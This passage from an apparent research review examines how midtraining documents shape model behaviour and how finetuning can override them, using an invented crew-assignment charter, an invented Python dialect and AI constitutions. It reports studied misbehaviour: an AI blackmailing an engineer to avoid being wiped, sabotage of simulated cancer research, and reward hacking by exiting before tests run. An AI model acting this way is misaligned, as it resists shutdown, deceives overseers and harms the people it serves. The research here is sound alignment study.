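Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the vocabulary cannot explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. But the effects were small, and one large model showed no increase after the first set. Later, more realistic training removed the most harmful effects and greatly weakened the rest. The models could also exaggerate already, so the documents only had to make that behaviour more or less likely.

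### A charter for assigning ships' crews

A rule that no pretraining text contains is a harder test. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, called runs. They named the task Dispatch. Their clerks follow a charter with seven clauses. A crew qualifies for a run if:

- its skill is at least equal to the run's difficulty;
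- it has completed fewer than three runs this week;
- it has the specialty the run requires, if any.

The clerk chooses the qualifying crew with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew with the most days since its last assignment, then the most deferrals this quarter, then the lowest registry rank. Nothing in the charter is about price.

Suppose a run has difficulty 4 and three crews are available, all with the right specialty.

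| Crew | Skill | Runs this week | Runs this year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uvara | 3 | 0 | 4 | 380 coins |
| Kest | 5 | 1 | 9 | 450 coins |
| Jorra | 4 | 2 | 6 | 570 coins |

A clerk who minimises cost picks Uvara. Under the charter, Uvara doesn't qualify because its skill is below 4. Kest and Jorra both qualify, and Jorra gets the run because it has had fewer this year. Jorra costs 1.5 times as much as Uvara, which is about the average difference in the experiment.

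Baines and colleagues taught the charter by midtraining, which is training on documents between pretraining and the stage that teaches a model to chat and do tasks. Their main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion weights. It trained four times on about 47,000 documents, such as incident reports and meeting minutes, for 190 million tokens in total. About half of the documents worked through a case, and the rest only described the practice. The researchers discarded any document that copied a long phrase from the charter or used a crew name reserved for testing. Other copies of the model trained on documents about clerks who minimise cost, or on unrelated text as a control.

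After general instruction tuning, every copy was finetuned on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the crew chosen under the charter is also the cheapest. In one assignment, for example, the only crew skilled enough for the run also has the lowest price. A model can therefore get every example right either by following the charter or by always choosing the cheapest crew.

### What 164 examples changed

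The researchers then tested the models on runs where the two rules pick different crews. They also repeated the finetuning after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favour one rule.

| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% favour cost | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
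| About minimising cost | 5% | 0% | 38% |

(How often GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew.)

The first column is good evidence that the models learned from the documents, because the finetuning was identical but one model followed the charter 90% of the time and another 5%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that models trained on different documents can learn different values from the same finetuning.

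The second column shows how easily finetuning can reverse this. Charter-following also fell in the smaller Gemma models, from 65% to 9% in Gemma-3-12B and from 75% to 5% in Gemma-3-27B. Increasing GLM-4.5-Air's charter midtraining to a billion tokens only raised its charter-following after finetuning from 13% to 17%.

But "2%" understates the strength of the conflicting evidence. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so every finetuning example that distinguished between them supported cost. The control model's result also changed a lot, from 37% to 5% or 77%, so these examples strongly affect any model, whatever it has read.

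A rough calculation suggests that the examples also weakened the documents' influence. When all the examples fitted both rules, the charter-trained model preferred the charter's crew to the cheapest by 90 to 7, while the control split 37 to 55, so the documents had multiplied the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest by about 19. If they had kept that influence after the 164 examples, the charter-trained model would have chosen the two crews about equally often. Instead it chose the cheapest 82% of the time, and the documents multiplied the odds by only about 3. The model also began to choose the charter's crew less often the more expensive it was.

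In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured cost, and the documents again lost most of their effect. Those examples show a clerk who follows the charter in half the cases where the rules conflict, so a model that does the same has learned correctly from the examples.

Documents can keep more of their effect than this when examples conflict with them. Baines and colleagues ran a similar test of the method from *Model Spec Midtraining*, measuring how often Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in simulated tasks. When 2% of the finetuning examples were changed to favour bad behaviour, the misbehaviour score rose from 0.06 to 0.31 in the model that had read the documents, and from 0.44 to 0.65 in the model that had not. The documents kept most of their advantage. One likely reason is that the other 98% of the examples supported the documents, whereas the other examples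 in Dispatch were neutral.

### Two clauses missing from finetuning

A developer who writes a long list of rules cannot demonstrate every one, and hopes that a model will follow the rest after reading about them. To test whether models do this, Baines and colleagues finetuned them on runs where the charter and cost differ and the clerk always follows the charter. Only five clauses decide the outcome in these examples. The weekly limit and the comparison of deferrals never do, so a model can get every example right without using them.

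Suppose a fourth crew, Ilyan, joins the earlier example with a skill of 5, the right specialty and three runs this year, all this week. Jorra is still the correct choice under the charter, because Ilyan has reached the weekly limit. A model that has learned only the five demonstrated clauses would pick Ilyan, because Ilyan has the fewest runs this year.

| Correct choices when a held-out clause decides | Control | Charter documents |
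|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 37% |

The control models did as well as the charter-trained ones on the five demonstrated clauses, at 96% or more, so finetuning can teach these clauses without any documents. Finetuning cannot explain GLM-4.5-Air's gain of 34 percentage points on the two undemonstrated clauses, so the model must have used what it had read. But a model that applies a clause 53% of the time hasn't reliably learned it. Gemma-3-27B's gain of 11 points is harder to interpret because the researchers trained only one model per condition, and chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gain.

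### Taking the worked cases out of the documents

Finetuning never demonstrated these two clauses, but some midtraining documents did. In one memo, four crews are tied on runs this year and on days since their last assignment, so the run goes to the crew with four deferrals. A model that only looked up similar stored text could use such cases.

Baines and colleagues therefore replaced the documents that worked through either of the two clauses with the same amount of text describing the clauses. They report that the gain from midtraining was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma-3-27B. It is unclear from the wording whether these are the shares of the gain that were lost or that remained. On either reading, descriptions alone worked less well than the original documents but still had some effect.

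In a related experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the researchers removed the worked cases for all seven clauses, then finetuned the model on examples that fit both rules. Midtraining on the usual documents had raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but midtraining on descriptions alone raised it only to 37%, about a third of the original gain. On the two held-out clauses, this smaller model improved little with either set of documents.

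Even these figures may overstate what models can learn from description alone. The instructions for writing the descriptive documents allowed short illustrations, and one sample memo says that a crew with three deferrals comes before a crew with one, which is nearly a worked example. Description and demonstration are hard to separate in natural text because people usually explain a rule by giving an example.

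### Reinforcement learning instead of examples

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, so Baines and colleagues tried it on runs where both rules lead to the same choice of crew. They added the weight changes from midtraining to the public chat version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B. After ordinary finetuning, the charter-trained model followed the charter more often than its control did. They report the margin as 34%, but it works out to 20 percentage points from their full table of results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the margin was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

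Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour already earns a reward. When both rules lead to the right answer, it may favour the rule the model can carry out more reliably in a single step. Comparing prices could be easier than working through seven clauses. The researchers did not test this explanation.

When the model could write out its reasoning, midtraining gave it a moderate advantage that shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

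### An invented version of Python

For a second test, Baines and colleagues made up a programming language called Python 4. Finetuning demonstrated four of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Four others appeared only in the midtraining documents. For example, programmers must write "AND" in capitals and put underscores in large numbers, as in 12_000. A negative index removes an item, so "abcd"[-3] drops the third letter and gives "abd", where ordinary Python would give "b".

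The researchers then set problems that each called for one particular rule.

| How often models used the rule | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rules, before finetuning | 16% | 39% | 76% |
| Demonstrated rules, after 1,024 examples | 83% | 88% | 91% |
| Held-out rules, before finetuning | 48% | 60% | 75% |
| Held-out rules, after 256 examples | 25% | 59% | 68% |
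| Held-out rules, after 1,024 examples | 9% | 24% | 50% |

Models without the Python 4 documents almost never used the held-out rules, so the documents had clearly taught these rules. Finetuning on other rules then made models use the held-out ones less. The finetuning examples did not contradict the held-out rules. The researchers kept only programs that ran without warnings, and the Python 4 interpreter warns about a lowercase "and". But they also removed every program that used a held-out rule. A model could learn from hundreds of programs without a single "AND" that programmers rarely write it.

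The average also hides differences between rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of underscores in large numbers rose from 57% to 63%, while use of capitalised "AND" fell from 65% to 22%.

The models got better at problems whose reference solutions used held-out rules, but they almost always solved them without using those rules. For example, they multiplied two matrices with nested lists instead of Python 4's built-in operator. Higher task success was therefore misleading as evidence that the models had learned to apply the rules.

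This experiment tests whether knowledge from documents survives finetuning on something else. It doesn't test learning from description alone, because the documents contained code that used the held-out rules. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, use of held-out rules rose to about 20%, while use of demonstrated rules passed 70%. Part of the rise for held-out rules may have come from the reward, which required programs without warnings and so could have taught some of those rules directly.

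### Not learned, or learned and overridden

A model that never learned a rule can make the same choices as one that learned it but follows another. In the test with 164 conflicting examples, the better explanation is that the examples overrode a rule the model had learned. Both versions of the charter-trained model started from the same midtrained weights, and one followed the charter 90% of the time after training on examples that gave no reason to prefer it. Those weights therefore already contained most of what the model needed to follow the charter.

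The version that usually chose the cheapest crew could still recite the charter. Baines and colleagues gave both versions a multiple-choice quiz on the clauses, asked them how they would pick a crew, and posed general questions about whether to follow a rule or make more money. The two versions gave nearly the same answers. Reciting a rule is weak evidence that a model can use it, since even the smallest GPT-3 could recall chatbot descriptions that it failed to act on. But the answers do show that finetuning had not erased the text of the charter, and that a developer who only asked the model questions like these would miss the change in its behaviour.

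A change of preference may not be the whole explanation, though. Reminding charter-trained versions of Gemma-3-27B to follow the charter made no significant difference unless the prompt listed the rules. If finetuning had only made the model prefer to choose by cost, naming the charter should have helped. The model could follow the rules when the prompt listed them, so it was not just ignoring instructions. Finetuning may have weakened the connection between the stored charter and the choice of crew, which would resemble knowing a fact but failing to use it.

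The evidence on the held-out rules is mixed. The Python 4 models had learned them, since they used them before finetuning, but they used them less afterwards. In Dispatch, the models, especially the smaller ones, may never have learned to use the two held-out clauses. When the reasoning model quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew, the researchers could not tell whether it had failed to recall some of the rules or had recalled them but did not apply them.

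These results come from two artificial tasks and a few families of open models, mostly with one training run per condition. The general instruction tuning was also much shorter than a commercial model's. Baines and colleagues copied public methods and expect that leading developers have better ones. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for commercial models, but the reversal after 164 examples appeared in all three main Dispatch models and is unlikely to be due to chance.

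Further training could help separate the two explanations, because a rule that finetuning has only suppressed should be easier to bring back than one the model never learned. Hu and colleagues found some evidence of this in models that showed very little reward-seeking after finetuning on helpful responses. When they rewarded these models for reward hacking, those that had earlier read about Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others. A similar test in Dispatch would retrain the cost-minimising models on a few examples of the five demonstrated clauses. If the charter-trained model then began to respect the weekly limit and the control did not, the clause must have survived the finetuning.

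## Training on documents about how an AI should behave

The charter for assigning crews has seven precise clauses, so it is easy to check whether a model follows them. Developers also train models on documents about broad principles, such as honesty and respect for human oversight, and hope that the models will apply them in situations the documents don't mention. Anthropic does this with its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave. A lookup table could store the constitution's sentences, but they contain few pairs of a situation and the right response to look up.

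### A constitution and a blackmail test

In one test scenario, an AI handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the wipe or threaten to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution does not directly mention such scenarios, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The models were also pretrained before Anthropic published the scenario.

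The rate of misbehaviour kept falling as the amount of text grew, up to the maximum tested, 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut it by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories described only ordinary difficult conversations. The stories narrated the AI's thoughts, for example as it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether this narration mattered, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

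They think the original problem was that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats, so when the model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on expectations about AIs from pretraining, many of them from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research in a simulated test much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

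### Reasons, examples and documents

Before trying documents, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Average misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with more of these examples. The researchers then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These looked much less like the tests, but three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the examples that gave reasons for resisting.

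This result is evidence against a fuzzy lookup, which should benefit most from the stored examples closest to the test. The content of the responses mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit the constitution better, and the misbehaviour rate was 19% without that step.

Li and colleagues trained models on documents, demonstrations, or both, then tested them in scenarios where an AI that handles email learns that its company may replace it. Training on both cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on demonstrations with written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents may help less when there are more demonstrations, because Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it had many more demonstrations of this kind.

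Another experiment varied how the documents presented five rules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own policies to justify harm 20% of the time. Adding more detailed subrules lowered this to 12%, while adding the same amount of explanation instead lowered it to 2%. If a model only retrieved the rule nearest to its situation, the subrules should have helped more, since they cover more situations.

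The format of the training data also matters. Kutasov and colleagues turned each constitution document into a chat in which the assistant answers a user's question with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, but they were only slightly better on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

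Training on documents may work better than training on chats partly because the model learns from more of the text. Chat training usually covers only the assistant's replies. In *Believe It or Not*, chats implanted false facts as well as documents did when the model also learned to predict the user's messages.

### Recall, conduct and reinforcement learning

A model could memorise the constitution without acting on it, as the crew-assigning models did with their charter. Kutasov and colleagues think their models did more than memorise it, because those that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. But these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text. More text could improve recall and conduct separately, so the correlation does not show that a model uses the text it recalls when it responds to the blackmail test.

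The effect also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them already trained on constitution documents, and trained them all on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth while continuing to improve. This is encouraging, but the reward favoured the same conduct as the documents. In the crew experiments, 164 examples favouring the opposite rule were enough to reverse the model's behaviour.

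### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used documents about particular choices, whereas Anthropic's were largely about principles. One of their questions is whether an AI that designs its successor should make it follow the developers' specification or preserve the AI's own values. For each of 2,671 such questions, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text in which one of the two kinds of document made up about 1%.

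| Pretraining text | Bad choices on questions with matching documents | Bad choices on questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Fuzzy lookup could explain the 9%, because each question had thousands of matching documents. The 6% is harder to explain that way, because those 1,503 questions came from textbooks that the researchers had not used to generate documents. Still, every question offered one good and one bad option, so a model could do well by learning that AIs in stories pick the option that sounds more cooperative. The documents about badly behaved AIs had no effect on the textbook questions, which suggests that the model learned little from those documents beyond the situations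 they described.

The benefit persisted after finetuning on chats and on people's preferred responses. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents in a pipeline closer to a commercial one. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another copy on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three copies to reason, using finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. None had safety training, which could have hidden or amplified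 the documents' effect.

The three models ranked in the expected order on the two-option questions by Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The two models trained on opposite documents scored about the same on most of the chat tests, which included some based on real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The average scores of all three models also did not differ significantly in simulated tasks where a model could secretly break rules or cheat at impossible coding problems.

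The blackmail test was an exception, because the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. Anthropic's best-known figure comes from that test, so OpenAI's results conflict with Anthropic's less than one would expect from the headlines.

### Comparing the designs

| | Training text | Amount | Later training | Where it helped |
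|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenarios with a good choice | 5.5 billion tokens | Chats and preferences, including safety | Two-option questions |
| OpenAI | The same kind of scenarios | 340 million | Reasoning, without safety | Two-option questions, blackmail |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Principles and stories | Up to 350 million | General chats, then harmlessness in some runs | Blackmail and other simulated tasks |

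The amount of text probably does not explain why OpenAI found so little effect. Anthropic used a similar amount, and Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from only 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining. After the same finetuning, the model trained on such documents only at the end made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout pretraining.

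Later training is a more likely reason. Li and colleagues found that documents work best alongside demonstrations of the same principles, and OpenAI's models had no such demonstrations. The kind of text may also matter, since a constitution gives reasons that apply to many situations. However, the scenarios also explained why the AI rejected the bad option. No one has varied these factors one at a time in the same model, so how much each contributes is unknown.

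The timing of this training could matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. In each reflection, an assistant uses a constitution to comment on the preceding text and cites the relevant articles. Another model with 3 billion weights got the same reflections only at the end of pretraining. They tested both models on new moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report that trial results for a life-saving drug were fabricated if doing so would stop patients getting the drug.

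Only the model trained on the reflections from the start chose better than models trained without them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others put learning and creativity first. The advantage of training on the reflections from the start rather than late was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. Late training was enough, however, to make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

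This seems to conflict with the finding by Tice and colleagues that late training is nearly as good. But their documents described AIs in situations much like the test questions, whereas the reflections were comments on ordinary web pages. Late training may be enough for behaviour close to the training text, while broader changes in values may require training to start earlier.

Baines and colleagues group Anthropic's work with a 2026 study of constitutional midtraining by Cho and colleagues. In both, according to Baines and colleagues, later training brings out an intended character, and midtraining is meant to extend that character to behaviour that finetuning does not cover. They consider their own test of the charter's two undemonstrated clauses analogous, and the documents helped only moderately in that test.

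### How deeply a model believes what it has read

If a model has only memorised a claim, it should abandon the claim under pressure or fail to use it elsewhere. *Believe It or Not* tested this with 24 false facts. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models mostly kept facts learned from synthetic documents, unless the facts were absurd, but often abandoned facts supplied in a prompt. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

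The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal state to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. So a model can represent a false claim from documents much as it represents ordinary knowledge. The researchers note that values may behave differently from these claims about the world.

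In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case where passing such tests was misleading. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Learning to reward hack can cause this. A known remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to reward hack, but its other behaviour stays much the same.

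Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could have the same effect in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 56,000 documents, about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then defended this view under adversarial questioning, applied it in related tasks and judged its own cheating more favourably. Next, they rewarded it for passing faulty tests on 103 coding problems. It could pass them only by cheating, for example by exiting the program before the tests ran.

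The documents did not protect the model. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Some of the misalignment was present before the model learned to cheat, but mainly on one test, and scores were still higher with the documents when that test was excluded. Inoculation prompting worked, so the idea could protect a model when it was in the prompt, but not when it appeared only in training documents.

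In another experiment, documents affected what a model learned later. Jose and Stastny trained the same original model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it justified its moral judgements by consequences much more often. Learning to cheat did not have this effect without the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and general bad behaviour.

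That explanation fits both results, but besides whether the association was new, the experiments also differed in what the documents had to do, which was to stop a change in the first and cause one in the second. Both experiments used a single model and a single set of coding problems, and the researchers acknowledge that more text or better documents might have worked.

### Drawing attention to a topic

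Documents about good behaviour might also work by drawing a model's attention to safety, regardless of their content. OpenAI raises this possibility because both document-trained models did at least as well as the third model on every chat test. If the content had mattered most, the documents about badly behaved AIs should have made the model do worse.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let a be the rate of good choices after documents about well-behaved AIs, m the rate after documents about badly behaved AIs, and b the rate without either. Then

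effect of the message = (a − m)/2, and effect of the topic = (a + m)/2 − b.

For Tice and colleagues' questions with matching documents, a is 91%, m is 49% and b is 55%, so the message accounts for 21 percentage points and the topic for 15. For the textbook questions, each accounts for 17 points. The message had almost no effect on most of OpenAI's chat tests, which are less similar to the documents. The calculation assumes that the messages of the two kinds of document have equally large effects in opposite directions. If documents about good behaviour have a larger effect, the calculation overestimates the effect of the topic.

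Anthropic's blackmail result cannot be divided this way, because the comparison was with models not trained on the documents. A better control would be a model trained on the same number of documents about a constitution with different values.

In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents. The first copy's documents explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's explained the same preferences by pro-American values. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Attention to cheese cannot explain the difference, because both sets of documents discussed cheese. Even if the documents also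 drew attention to price or to America, that wouldn't explain why the first copy preferred cheap things to expensive ones.

A model can also believe a factual claim without bringing it up often. In *Believe It or Not*, adding a special marker to the start of each synthetic document and mixing in ordinary web pages made models much less likely to bring up an implanted fact where it was irrelevant, but they still largely believed it. OpenAI mixed no other text with its documents, which may have made their topic unusually prominent.

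In the reward-hacking experiment, drawing attention to the link between cheating and misalignment may have strengthened it. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents had this effect, although they were meant to remove the link. One sample document begins by recalling that researchers once saw reward hacking as a warning.

### Bringing out a character

A related explanation comes from the persona selection model, which Minder and colleagues build on. According to this account, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, and later training forms the assistant from some of them. Stories about admirable AIs would then make the assistant more likely to resemble an admirable character that the model had already learned to imitate. This would explain why changing the name "Claude" in a scenario affected the model's conduct.

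The model does not always identify with the character it has read about. After training on constitution documents, Anthropic's models gave different answers to questions about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained when finetuning included good examples of the assistant following the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. The smallest GPT-3 could similarly describe the fictitious chatbots but not imitate them. Minder and colleagues found that their reflections helped less when the later chats did not match the character in the reflections.

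However, models can also learn traits that no familiar character is likely to have. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes finetuning on stories about people but no AIs. In the stories, when someone said "don't", helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. In ordinary chats, the finetuned assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit. The characters' resemblance to the assistant therefore affected which habit the model adopted, but the habit itself came from the stories.

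In another experiment, only 100 of the 6,000 stories showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on the stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. The test conversations covered situations absent from the stories, though the stories did demonstrate the behaviour.

A third set of stories came closer to testing a principle without demonstrations. The characters gave good advice about spreadsheets and never said they disliked them, but the narration showed their reluctance through body language. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when offered an alternative. No character in the stories made such a choice, so the model must have inferred the preference and applied it to a new kind of decision.
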